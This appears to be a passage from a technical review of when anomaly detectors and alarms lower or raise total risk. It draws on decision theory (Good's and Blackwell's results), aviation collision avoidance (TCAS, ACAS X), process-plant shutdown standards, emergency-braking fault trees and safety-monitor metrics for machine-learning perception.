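Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on many facts to one based on few. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the answer is older than Good's paper. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

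Without the information, a decision maker has to choose one action for every case. With it, she can sort the cases by what she observes and choose the best action for each group. The total cannot be worse than before, because she could still choose the original action in every group. If $H(a,k)$ is the yearly harm from taking action $a$ whenever the observation is $k$, then

$$\sum_k \min_a H(a,k) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_k H(a,k).$$

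The two sides are equal when one action is best whatever she observes. The information is then worthless, but harmless.

In the example plant, staff can either respond as if there were an anomaly or carry on as usual. Suppose they keep up all their old checks, so an anomaly they don't respond to does 10 units of harm, the same as without the detector.

| Hours | Harm per year if staff respond | Harm per year if they carry on | Better choice |
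|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, false positive rate 1% | 12.4 | 18 | Respond |
| Alarm, false positive rate 2% | 21.1 | 18 | Carry on |
| Silence, at either rate | More than 850 | 2 | Carry on |

With the 1% detector, the best policy is to respond to alarms and otherwise carry on, which lowers the yearly harm to 14.4 units. With the 2% detector, the best policy is to ignore the alarms, which leaves the harm at the baseline of 18 + 2 = 20 units.

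The guarantee depends on being able to ignore the detector. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information as the value of the best policy that may depend on the information, minus the value of the best policy that takes the same action every time. This difference cannot be negative, because taking the same action every time is still allowed once the information arrives. If a plant forbids that policy, the guarantee no longer holds.

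Good's theorem compares having some information with having none, while *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares two sources of information. It uses a definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, such as normal and anomalous, the comparison depends only on the two error rates. A detector with fewer misses and no more false alarms is therefore at least as good for every plant, whatever its harms. If one detector has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms, the better choice may depend on the harms. Having no detector ranks last, or ties for last, because it provides no information.

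### The break-even precision

The table above implies a minimum precision for a useful alarm. If a share $q$ of alarms is correct, responding to an alarm prevents $q(h_0-h_{TP})$ units of harm on average and causes $(1-q)h_{FP}$. Responding is worthwhile only if $q$ is greater than

$$q^{*} = \frac{h_{FP}}{h_{FP} + h_0 - h_{TP}} = \frac{0.1}{8.1} \approx 1.2\%.$$

Staff should respond to alarms from the 1% detector, which has a precision of 2.0%, but not to those from the 2% detector, whose precision of 1.0% is too low. If a rule makes them respond to the 2% detector anyway, its 175 false alarms a year cause 17.5 units of harm, while its 1.8 correct alarms prevent only 14.4. The difference accounts for 3.1 units of the 3.9-unit rise. The other 0.8 comes from misses, because staff who rely on the detector react late when it raises no alarm.

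The best-threshold rule gave 0.8% for the same plant because it assumes that staff already rely on the detector, so an anomaly they ignore does 14 units of harm instead of 10.

The full break-even precision has to cover the extra harm from misses as well:

$$q^{*}_{\text{full}} = \frac{h_{FP}}{h_{FP} + (h_0-h_{TP}) - \frac{1-s}{s}(h_{FN}-h_0)}.$$

For the plant, this is about 1.3%. The simpler formula contains only harms, so a precision that is ample for one response can be far too low for another. If operators respond to an alarm by glancing at a second gauge, and a false alarm does 0.01 units of harm, a precision of 0.12% is enough. An automatic shutdown that does 1 unit of harm requires a precision above 11%.

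### How real detectors break the assumptions

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out the assumptions behind Good's proof. Making the observation must use up nothing of value, and it must not change the state of the world or the options available afterwards. The decision maker must also update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then chooses the worst option. The proof also assumes that one person receives the information, makes the choice and bears the result.

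Each assumption can fail in a plant, and each failure increases a particular term in the four-term sum.

| Assumption | How a detector can break it | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to ignore the signal | Software or a rule forces a response to every alarm | $n_{FP}h_{FP}$ |
| Same options as before | The plant removes or relaxes an older safeguard | $h_{FN}$, $h_{TN}$ |
| Correct beliefs | Staff trust alarms or silence too much | $n_{FP}h_{FP}$, $h_{FN}$ |
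| No cost | False alarms use up attention and time | $h_{FP}$, $h_{TP}$ |
| One decision maker | The person who responds does not bear the harm | $n_{FP}h_{FP}$ |

A detector can raise overall risk when every alarm forces a response. If the plant connects the 1% detector to an automatic shutdown, and each unnecessary shutdown does 1 unit of harm, the 87.6 false alarms a year do 87.6 units of harm. The total rises to 94 units, nearly five times the baseline. The same detector reduced risk when people checked its alarms first. A written procedure that requires a shutdown after every alarm would have the same effect as the automatic shutdown.

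**Lost safeguards.** Skyrms illustrates a change in the available options with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it beforehand to check that it is dry, so it is already used up when he needs it.

A plant does something similar if it pays for a detector by ending its operators' rounds. Suppose an undetected anomaly does 10 units of harm with the rounds and 60 without them. The 1% detector misses 0.2 anomalies a year, which now do 12 units of harm, bringing total harm to 24.4. Staff can't get back to the baseline by ignoring the alarms, because the two yearly anomalies would then do 120 units. The break-even precision for responding falls to about 0.2%, so almost any alarm is worth a response, but the plant is less safe than before even if staff always make the best choice.

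Believing an alarm too readily is more dangerous than doubting it. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example with two equally likely states. Doing nothing yields 0, while acting gains 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad one, so acting is worthwhile only if the good state is more than 60% likely. A favourable signal raises that probability from 50% to 56%, which is not enough. Someone who overreacts to the signal and puts the probability at 62.5% will act and lose about 1.9 on average.

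Whitmeyer credits earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri with showing that people who underreact to information are never worse off than they would be with none. They may miss an opportunity, but they then do what they would have done anyway. People who overreact can lose any amount, depending on the decision they face. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) models people who give weak signals too much weight, which suggests that the least informative detectors may be the most likely to cause this harm.

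The same asymmetry appears at the plant. Staff who wrongly believe that most alarms are correct will respond to the 2% detector and add 3.1 units of harm a year. If they wrongly dismiss the 1% detector, they lose a benefit of 5.6 units, but harm stays at the baseline as long as they keep up their old checks.

Staff can also rely too much on the absence of an alarm. When a detector with 90% sensitivity raises no alarm, the chance of an anomaly falls to about a tenth of what it was, which may justify skipping an expensive check, but at 50% sensitivity the chance only halves. If in both cases staff take the absence of an alarm as proof that there is no anomaly, they will skip checks that were still worth making, and each miss will do more harm.

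Underreaction can still make results worse when a plant upgrades its alarms. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, a person's beliefs move only half as far as they should. When a signal puts the probability of the good state at either 0 or 75%, she still acts when she should and gains 5 on average. A more detailed signal splits the higher reading into 62.5% and 87.5%. She should act on both, but because she underreacts, the 62.5% reading leaves her belief below 60%. She therefore does nothing, and her average gain falls to about 4.6. By the same logic, replacing a simple alarm with amber and red warnings could make a sceptical crew perform slightly worse.

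### Uncertain base rates and divided responsibility

Even well-informed staff may not know the base rate of a rare fault. Suppose the evidence for the example plant is consistent with one to four anomalies a year. The 2% detector's precision could then be between 0.5% and 2.0%, a range that includes the break-even value of 1.2%.

One cautious rule is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. At four anomalies a year, responding to every alarm causes 28.7 units of harm and ignoring them causes 40, so the rule favours responding. But if there is actually only one anomaly a year, responding causes 20.3 units and ignoring causes 10, so following the rule doubles the risk. Iskandar considers such a rule suitable for a regulator who wants protection against unsupported optimism, but warns that it can be too conservative when the range of possibilities is wide.

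Philosophers disagree about how far Good's theorem holds under such uncertainty. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that it does not extend to imprecise beliefs under several plausible decision theories. The result depends partly on how a theory treats a series of decisions. In Iskandar's framework, the decision maker chooses a complete policy before seeing the signal, and the policies available always include ignoring it. Someone who makes a new decision after each alarm may not follow the policy that looked best beforehand.

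Divided responsibility is a problem even when everyone knows the probabilities. Economists use the term *Bayesian persuasion* for situations in which one party controls what another learns before the other acts. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which the first party's expected payoff falls from about 0.71 to zero when the second learns the true state. The two want different things, so the second party uses the information to make choices that are better by its own standards but worse by the first party's.

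An operator in the example plant might face serious blame for ignoring a real alarm but none for responding unnecessarily. If preventable harm therefore matters ten times as much to the operator as to the plant, the operator's break-even precision is about 0.12%. It then makes sense for the operator to respond to every alarm from the 2% detector, even though this increases the plant's total harm.

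### False alarms and the next response

An alarm can also do harm simply by sounding. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* illustrates the general point with a reader who may sensibly refuse to learn who the villain is before choosing a book, because knowing would spoil the crime novel. Staff who ignore an alarm still have to hear it and decide to dismiss it. If each dismissal does 0.01 units of harm, ignoring all 177 of the 2% detector's alarms in a year adds 1.8 units to the baseline.

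False alarms also affect how people respond to later alarms. This effect is central to Paté-Cornell's 1986 model, in which the response depends on what people remember about the quality of earlier alerts, and the consequences depend on lead time, the time between the alert and the damage.

Paté-Cornell later explained the trade-off with a smoke alarm that sounds when the smoke in a room passes a set density. A low threshold gives people more time to escape but causes more false alerts, and people may eventually switch the alarm off. A high threshold keeps their trust but may leave too little time to act. The best setting is one at which people still respond and have enough time, so it is not the most sensitive setting, even if each false alert does very little harm in itself.

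A miss can also damage trust, so making the detector less sensitive doesn't always make people more responsive to its alarms. Staff may also remember a successful warning as another false alarm because, as Paté-Cornell notes, the incident people prevent by acting on a signal in time is rarely visible.

At the example plant, the best threshold setting changes when staff respond to a smaller share of alarms. Assume that each false alarm in a year lowers that share by half a percentage point, and that an anomaly staff ignore does 14 units of harm because they still rely on the detector. The table shows four threshold settings for one hypothetical detector.

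| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Share of alarms staff respond to | Harm per year at that share | Harm per year if they responded to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 45% | 91% | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 78% | 18.3 | 15.6 |
| 1% | 90% | 56% | 20.8 | 15.2 |
| 2% | 96% | 12% | 27.3 | 22.5 |

If staff responded to every alarm, the 1% setting would be the best of the four. When false alarms make staff respond less often, the 0.5% setting is best because staff respond to more of its alarms, even though it catches fewer anomalies. In that case, the 1% setting makes the plant less safe than it was without a detector.

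Staff may also ignore alarms because they lack time. At the 1% setting, the detector raises about 89 alarms a year. If the staff can respond to only a share $r$ of them, and can't tell which ones are real, the yearly harm is

$$R = 28 - 12.8\,r.$$

The break-even share is about 62%. If they have time for fewer than 56 of the 89 alarms, the detector raises risk.

Losing trust in the alarms does not by itself raise harm above the baseline. If staff had kept up all their old checks, the yearly harm would be 20 − 5.6*r*, which returns to 20 when they ignore every alarm (*r* = 0), because an ignored alarm neither prevents harm nor wastes time. Harm rises above the baseline only if staff have relaxed their other checks, if false alarms take time from other work, or if distrust spreads to older alarms that used to get a prompt response.

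Roulston and Smith worked out how much the threshold for a weather warning should change when false alarms reduce the response. In their simplest version, the forecast probability of bad weather is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold $t$. A service that warns at a 30% chance of bad weather therefore gets a 30% response. If $c$ is the cost of protective action divided by the loss it prevents, the expected cost as a share of that loss is

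$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} + t\,c\,(1-t) - \tfrac{t}{2}\,(1-t^2).$$

If everyone responded, the best threshold would be $c$, so a very cheap precaution would justify a warning even when the risk was very low. With the falling response, the best threshold for a cheap precaution is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%. This threshold reduces expected losses from 50% of the maximum to about 31%. A threshold near zero would get almost no response and so prevent almost no losses. Roulston and Smith point out that Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which would look far too high if everyone responded.

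The benefit of changing the threshold depends on how rare the event is and how well users tolerate false alarms. With a cost ratio of 0.01 and users who are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. When events are rare and users are very intolerant, changing the threshold cuts it by less than 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give for rare events. Roulston and Smith also say the relationship between false alarms and response is poorly understood, so a plant would need to measure it among its own staff before relying on this kind of calculation.

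### Why a high error rate does not decide the sign

A detector with a high error rate does not necessarily raise overall risk. The 1% detector reduces the plant's risk even though 98% of its alarms are false. The 2% detector, with 99% of its alarms false, leaves the harm at 20 if staff ignore it without any added burden and keep up their old checks.

A detector that is rarely wrong can also raise overall risk. A much better detector, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, would be right in 99.99% of its decisions. It would raise less than one false alarm a year and miss one anomaly every 50 years. With the usual harms, the total would be only 4.3 units a year. But suppose this record impresses the managers, and they cancel inspections that used to find slow wear, which the detector's sensors cannot register. If the undetected wear does 16 units of harm a year, the total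 rises to 20.3, and the plant is less safe than it was before the detector was installed.

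## Safety models of particular systems: aircraft, plants and cars

Operators who respond to an alarm can't observe what would have happened without it, as Winder and Kuchar (2000) point out for aircraft in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*. But in a simulation, engineers can run the same encounter with and without the alerting system and count the accidents each time. Aviation engineers have tested collision warnings on simulated encounters since the early 1980s.

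### Aircraft: the risk ratio and induced risk

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that it tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and projects their paths and its own aircraft's path forward in straight lines. If two aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, so it is not a learned anomaly detector, but its decisions have the same four outcomes.

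Analysts usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The standard measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}.$$

A risk ratio of 1 is break-even, and anything higher means that the system raises the risk.

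*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) calculated it from 500,000 simulated encounters. The simulated aircraft flew like those in nine months of US radar data, which contained 393,077 real encounters.

| Encounter | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61% | 1.59% |
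| Both have TCAS but one pilot does not respond | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.45% | 12.29% |

TCAS version 7.1 divides the risk by about 63 when both pilots respond and by about 8 when the other aircraft has no TCAS. Both results meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's targets, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives as 4% against equipped aircraft and 18% against unequipped ones. With the same software, the risk is six times higher if one pilot ignores the instruction than if both obey.

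The risk ratio is the sum of unresolved risk and induced risk. Unresolved risk comes from near collisions that would have happened without the system and that it failed to prevent. Induced risk comes from near collisions that happen only because of the system. To separate them, Drumm (1996) compared each simulated encounter with the same encounter without TCAS, called the "planned encounter". According to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), some induced cases are normal when aircraft manoeuvre around each other, but a large number may mean that the logic creates a hazard in particular conditions.

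Induced risk needs a separate check because most encounters are harmless. In the US model, only 3 encounters in 1,000 would end in a near collision without TCAS. If TCAS turned just one in 1,000 of the harmless encounters into a near collision, induced risk alone would bring the risk ratio to 33%. The total risk ratio against unequipped aircraft is 12.29%, so the true rate can be at most about one in 2,700.

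Even a system with a very good risk ratio can cause an unacceptable number of accidents. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) examined two known problems with TCAS version 7.0. The system sometimes failed to reverse an instruction when an encounter changed, and some pilots misunderstood the spoken command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and did the opposite. EUROCONTROL estimated that these problems would lead to one collision every 9.5 years, or 7.6 per billion flight hours. This was more than seven times the tolerable rate for catastrophes caused by equipment. Some of the aircraft might have collided without TCAS, so not all of these collisions would be induced.

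Version 7.1 corrected the reversal logic and changed the command to "Level off, level off". In simulated encounters where the new version changed the vertical gap between two aircraft, it widened the gap 91% of the time and narrowed it the other 9%, even though the upgrade reduced risk overall.

### What the risk ratio leaves out

A system's risk ratio depends on the airspace. Espindle and colleagues got lower ratios from the US model than from the European one, partly because more of the aircraft in US encounters were flying level, and TCAS estimates altitude less accurately when the other aircraft is climbing or descending. But US aircraft met each other seven times as often, so the US model still had more near collisions per flight hour.

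Most encounter models include only two aircraft, although a pilot who levels off to avoid one could fly into the path of another. To check whether the new command would cause this, Espindle and colleagues examined radar records from Boston. In two-thirds of the encounters that the command would affect, a third aircraft was nearby. In simulation, the command caused no extra alerts with those aircraft, but the simulator could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded events. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) extended encounter models to cases with several threatening aircraft.

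The risk ratio also ignores every harm except collisions. The ACASA project's *Final Report on Studies on the Safety of ACAS in Europe* (2002) assessed collision avoidance systems only by how well they prevented mid-air collisions. In January 2001, a near collision between two airliners over Japan injured people on board, but a risk ratio would count it the same as one that hurt nobody. Winder and Kuchar warn designers not to define the hazard too narrowly, because a system that ignores terrain may steer an aircraft into it.

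Unnecessary alerts don't count in the risk ratio unless they cause a near collision. Analysts report their frequency separately, and TCAS has produced more of them as air traffic has grown. Engineers designed its successor, ACAS X, to account for them by assigning a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision to find the expected penalty for each instruction in each situation. In flight, the system chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty, which may be to give no instruction. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X improves on TCAS in both safety and alert rates.

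The penalty ACAS X assigns to an unnecessary alert is a design setting, not a measurement of harm. The developers spent 15 months adjusting the system to balance safety against nuisance. Katz and colleagues say that unnecessary alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system. But the table of penalties has no entry for how many false alerts a pilot has already heard, so the modeled delay before the pilot responds is the same after one false alert as after fifty.

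### Kuchar's method for evaluating alerts

James Kuchar, a co-author of the TCAS analysis, developed a more general method in the mid-1990s. He set it out in a doctoral thesis, *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems* (1995), and in a journal article the following year. At the moment when an alert might sound, a model estimates two probabilities. $P_N$ is the chance of an accident if everyone carries on as before, and $P_A$ is the chance of one if the alert sounds and people respond. From these come

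$$P(\text{unnecessary alert}) = 1-P_N, \qquad P(\text{successful alert}) = 1-P_A.$$

A System Operating Characteristic curve plots the probability of a successful alert against the probability of an unnecessary one for every threshold. It resembles an ROC curve, but an alert is successful only if no accident follows it, not whenever the detector is right. An early alert leaves plenty of time to escape but is often unnecessary, while a late one may come when escape is no longer possible. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) applies the method to road vehicles, where it can compare different sensors, or braking with swerving.

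An alert lowers the risk only if $P_A$ is smaller than $P_N$, so the break-even line is the diagonal of the plot. Suppose the chance of an accident is 2% if the driver carries on ($P_N$) and 0.1% if the driver brakes ($P_A$). The alert is unnecessary 98% of the time, but it cuts the risk by a factor of 20. If the road were crowded and braking carried a 3% chance of an accident, the same alert would raise the risk by half.

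Winder and Kuchar describe two ways to protect aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. One existing system alerts controllers when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the two approach paths, much as an anomaly detector flags a departure from normal. An experimental system developed at MIT instead simulates the escape manoeuvre and sounds an alert when the chance of a collision during that manoeuvre reaches one in 1,000. An aircraft can therefore behave oddly without triggering an alert, as long as the other can still escape safely.

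### Process plants: failure on demand and spurious trips

Chemical plants and refineries rely on automatic shutdown systems. The international standard IEC 61508 covers the design of electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers their design in the process industries. For a shutdown function that rarely has to act, the main measure is the probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the function does nothing when a dangerous condition occurs, which equals one minus its sensitivity. The lowest safety integrity level allows a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each of the three higher levels is ten times stricter than the one below it.

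IEC 61508 classifies a fault that causes an unnecessary shutdown (a spurious trip) as a "safe" failure. IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips, but this rate does not count towards the safety integrity level.

Designers can improve a system's safety rating by accepting more false trips, or unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, and each misses one dangerous rise in ten, independently of the other. If either sensor can shut the plant down, the pair misses one rise in 100, but false trips roughly double. If both must detect the rise before the plant shuts down, false trips become rare, but the pair misses 19 in 100.

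A "safe" failure can still hurt someone. A sudden shutdown changes temperatures and pressures quickly, stresses pipes and upsets connected units. Workers then have to restart the plant, often by hand and with some protections temporarily bypassed. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after an unnecessary trip, so its cooling systems have to work.

An event tree can include both kinds of failure in one calculation. It begins with an event and follows each branch to an outcome, multiplying the probabilities along the way. In a hypothetical chemical plant, the pressure in a reactor exceeds the safe limit once every ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100. The plant adds an anomaly detector that can also shut the reactor down. The detector catches 80% of the cases that the shutdown system misses, but it also causes two spurious trips a year. One restart in 1,000 leads to an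 accident as bad as a rupture.

| Starting event | Times per year | What follows | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpressure | 0.1 | Shutdown system works (99%) | 0 |
| Overpressure | 0.1 | Shutdown system fails (1%), detector works (80%) | 0 |
| Overpressure | 0.1 | Shutdown system fails (1%), detector fails (20%) | 0.0002 |
| False alarm | 2 | Trip, then normal restart (99.9%) | 0 |
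| False alarm | 2 | Trip, then accident during restart (0.1%) | 0.002 |

The tree leaves out restarts after real overpressures, which are almost equally common with and without the detector. The reactor has 0.001 accidents a year without the detector, all of them ruptures. The detector cuts ruptures by 80% but raises total accidents to 0.0022 a year. Total accidents would be the same with or without the detector if it caused 0.8 spurious trips a year, or about one every 15 months.

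### A risk calculation for people and automatic systems

Some published calculations for process plants omit the spurious-trip branches. In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) estimated the risk of an explosion in a vessel that separates gas from liquid. Wen studied collaboration between humans and AI, but counted conventional control and shutdown systems as AI and left learned controllers for later work.

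Wen began with a case published in 2018 that included no human action. Over a year, the pressure control loop had a 1.34% chance of failing and the emergency shutdown had a 6.08% chance. An accident required both to fail, so its probability was 0.0134 × 0.0608, or about 8 in 10,000.

Wen then added people to the analysis, using two methods. Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of safeguards that engineers treat as independent. Wen gave the control system, the automatic shutdown and the manual shutdown a 1% chance of failure each, and gave the operator's response to an alarm a 10% chance. A Bayesian network instead models how particular causes, such as a failed sensor or a tired operator, affect the chance of an accident.

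| Calculation | Human action included? | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Original fault tree | No | 8.15 in 10,000 |
| Layer-of-protection analysis | Yes | 1 in 10 million |
| Bayesian network, best case | Yes | 7.6 in a million |
| Bayesian network, worst case | Yes | 1.1 in 10,000 |

Wen concludes that people can compensate for much of the risk from failures of the automatic systems. But most of the improvement in the layer calculation follows from its assumptions. Wen assumes that automatic control and shutdown each have a 1% chance of failing, which would give an accident probability of 1 in 10,000 without people. The two human layers reduce this by a factor of 1,000, because Wen assumes that operators miss only one alarm in ten and fail at one manual shutdown in 100. If false alarms made operators ignore half of all alarms, the accident probability would be five times as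 high.

The Bayesian network gives a risk 76 to 1,100 times higher than the layer calculation does. Some of this difference may come from causes that affect several safeguards at once, but the network's inputs are also more pessimistic. For example, a sensor has a 10.5% to 21.5% chance of failure in the network, compared with 1% for the whole control system in the layer calculation.

Wen mentions spurious actions by controllers as a problem but counts an accident only when every protection fails. Adding another automatic shutdown to the layer calculation can therefore only reduce the estimated risk, even if that shutdown trips the plant needlessly every day.

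### Cars: a fault tree for emergency braking

*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) models both missed and false braking in a simulated car. The car brakes when its object detector, a neural network, finds a pedestrian or vehicle in a camera image. An out-of-distribution detector, which is an anomaly detector for the network's inputs, checks whether each image resembles the training images. If an image does not, for example because of heavy rain, the car also brakes.

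Each component has the usual four outcomes, plus a fifth: it may run out of time and give no answer.

| Outcome | Object detector | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Finds a real obstacle | Flags an unfamiliar image |
| False positive | Reports an obstacle on a clear road | Flags a familiar image |
| True negative | Reports nothing on a clear road | Passes a familiar image |
| False negative | Misses an obstacle | Passes an unfamiliar image |
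| Missed deadline | Gives no answer | Gives no answer |

An anomaly detector can correctly flag an image as unfamiliar and still make the car brake unnecessarily. For example, it might flag heavy rain on an empty road.

The fault tree traces the two possible failures of the whole system back to their causes. The car fails to brake for an obstacle only if the object detector misses it and the anomaly detector raises no alarm. It brakes unnecessarily if either component triggers the brakes on a clear road. Adding the anomaly detector therefore makes missed braking less likely and false braking more likely.

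Both components also share one small graphics processor and have 250 milliseconds to process each image. Larger images make an obstacle easier to find but take longer to process. The anomaly detector takes processing time from the object detector, which may then miss its deadline, so that the car fails to brake for an obstacle. The anomaly detector can cause this harm even if its output is correct.

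Yuhas and Easwaran gave missed braking a severity of 3, because it can cause a head-on collision, and false braking a severity of 1, because another car may hit the vehicle from behind. They treated the risk from correct decisions as negligible, so the four-term sum reduces to

$$R = 3\,P(\text{missed braking}) + P(\text{false braking}).$$

A search program then tried different image sizes, thresholds and types of anomaly detector, without letting average processor use exceed that of the original system. The best system without an anomaly detector had a risk of 0.634. The best combined system had a risk of 0.210 at the same speed of four images a second. At three images a second the risk was 0.274, and at five the hardware could not keep up.

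The 42.3% reduction reported in the abstract is the absolute fall in the risk score (0.423), which is 67% of the original risk. In the combined system, the best object detector also used smaller images and a lower threshold. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that adding an anomaly detector could increase risk if it and the object detector aren't designed together.

### How far the braking result can be trusted

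The calculation assumes that, when both components finish on time, their results are independent. The anomaly detector is then no more likely to raise an alarm when the object detector is wrong than when it is right. Let $a$ be the share of images it flags, $m$ the share in which the object detector misses an obstacle, and $c$ the share showing a clear road on which it correctly reports nothing. Leaving out missed deadlines, the paper's formulas give a net effect of

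$$\Delta R = a\,(c-3m).$$

The formula assumes that each alarm has the same average effect, so if alarms reduce risk at all, the best policy is to brake at every image. An anomaly detector is useful because it can raise alarms mainly when the object detector is likely to fail, which the assumption rules out. The formula may therefore understate the benefit of a good detector, and it would overstate the benefit of one that fails on the same images as the object detector.

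A car that braked at every image would never miss an obstacle. Its risk score would equal the share of images that show a clear road. If that share were about one in five, constant braking would score as well as the best combined system.

False braking accounts for most of the remaining risk of 0.210, so it must occur in more than 10% of the images. At four images a second, that would be over 1,500 false braking commands an hour. However, the images are not typical of normal driving, because eight of the ten rain levels in the dataset count as unfamiliar. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that the result is valid only if the test data match what the car will meet on the road.

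The comparison with the original system may also be biased towards the new design. As printed, the formula for the original system counts every missed deadline of the object detector as a failure to brake for an obstacle, even on a clear road. The formula for the combined system counts a missed deadline only if there is an obstacle. The study shows how to combine errors, delays and severities in one model, but it doesn't establish that this anomaly detector would make a real car safer.

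### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The braking model needs someone to decide how many rear-end collisions are as bad as a head-on one. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, avoid this by reporting safety and usefulness separately. Let $S$ be a system's average safety score and $M$ its average progress with its task. A monitor, such as an anomaly detector that checks a neural network, then has three measures:

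$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}}\\
\text{residual hazard} &= S_{\text{perfect network}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}\\
\text{availability cost} &= M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}
\end{aligned}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without the monitor. If the safety gain is negative, the monitor makes the system less safe.

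Many researchers use a simpler version that only counts decisions. Safety gain is the share of cases in which the monitor catches an error, and availability cost is the share in which it rejects a correct answer. In this version, safety gain cannot be negative because false alarms are assumed to reduce only availability.

Guerin and colleagues compared the two versions in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They added rain, glare, noise and other problems to the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or detected objects appeared suddenly.

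| Method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors in images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Simulating whole journeys | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged by its decisions, the monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. In the simulated journeys, it prevented only half the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Availability fell so far partly because each run ended once the car had stopped, whereas a real car could drive on. The safety score also counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so a rear-end crash caused by a false stop would not have counted.

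The other example was a drone searching for an emergency landing site. Its monitor rejects sites that appear to contain a road or building. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. Counting correct rejections gave a safety gain of 0.805, but comparing the final landing places gave only 0.108. In some cases the gain was negative, because the monitor rejected a good site and left the drone with a worse one.

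Stopping or refusing to act is not always safe. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a neural network would be safe, though not very useful, if its monitor issued a warning on every input. This is true only if the system can respond safely to the warnings, and a drone over a city may not be able to.

Researchers still use these measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied them to a driving monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), applied them to a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues added three monitors. One checks the aircraft's position and angle, another checks properties of the image such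 as brightness, and the third looks for unusual activity inside the network.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Network activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

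Together, the monitors catch nearly half the errors but reject about 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the 0.097 the monitors achieved. They reject 3.2 correct results for each error they catch. Even if rejecting an error always prevents its harm, the monitors are worth using only if an error does more than 3.2 times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

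### When the monitor and the system fail together

A monitor is less useful if it tends to fail on the same inputs as the system it checks. Guerin and colleagues credit Popov and Strigini with introducing the idea of checker coverage in 2010, to describe how well a checker protects the main component from its own failures. If $p(x)$ is the chance that the main system fails on input $x$, and $q(x)$ is the chance that the monitor would miss the failure, the probability of an undetected failure is

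$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = \bar p\,\bar q + \operatorname{Cov}(p,q).$$

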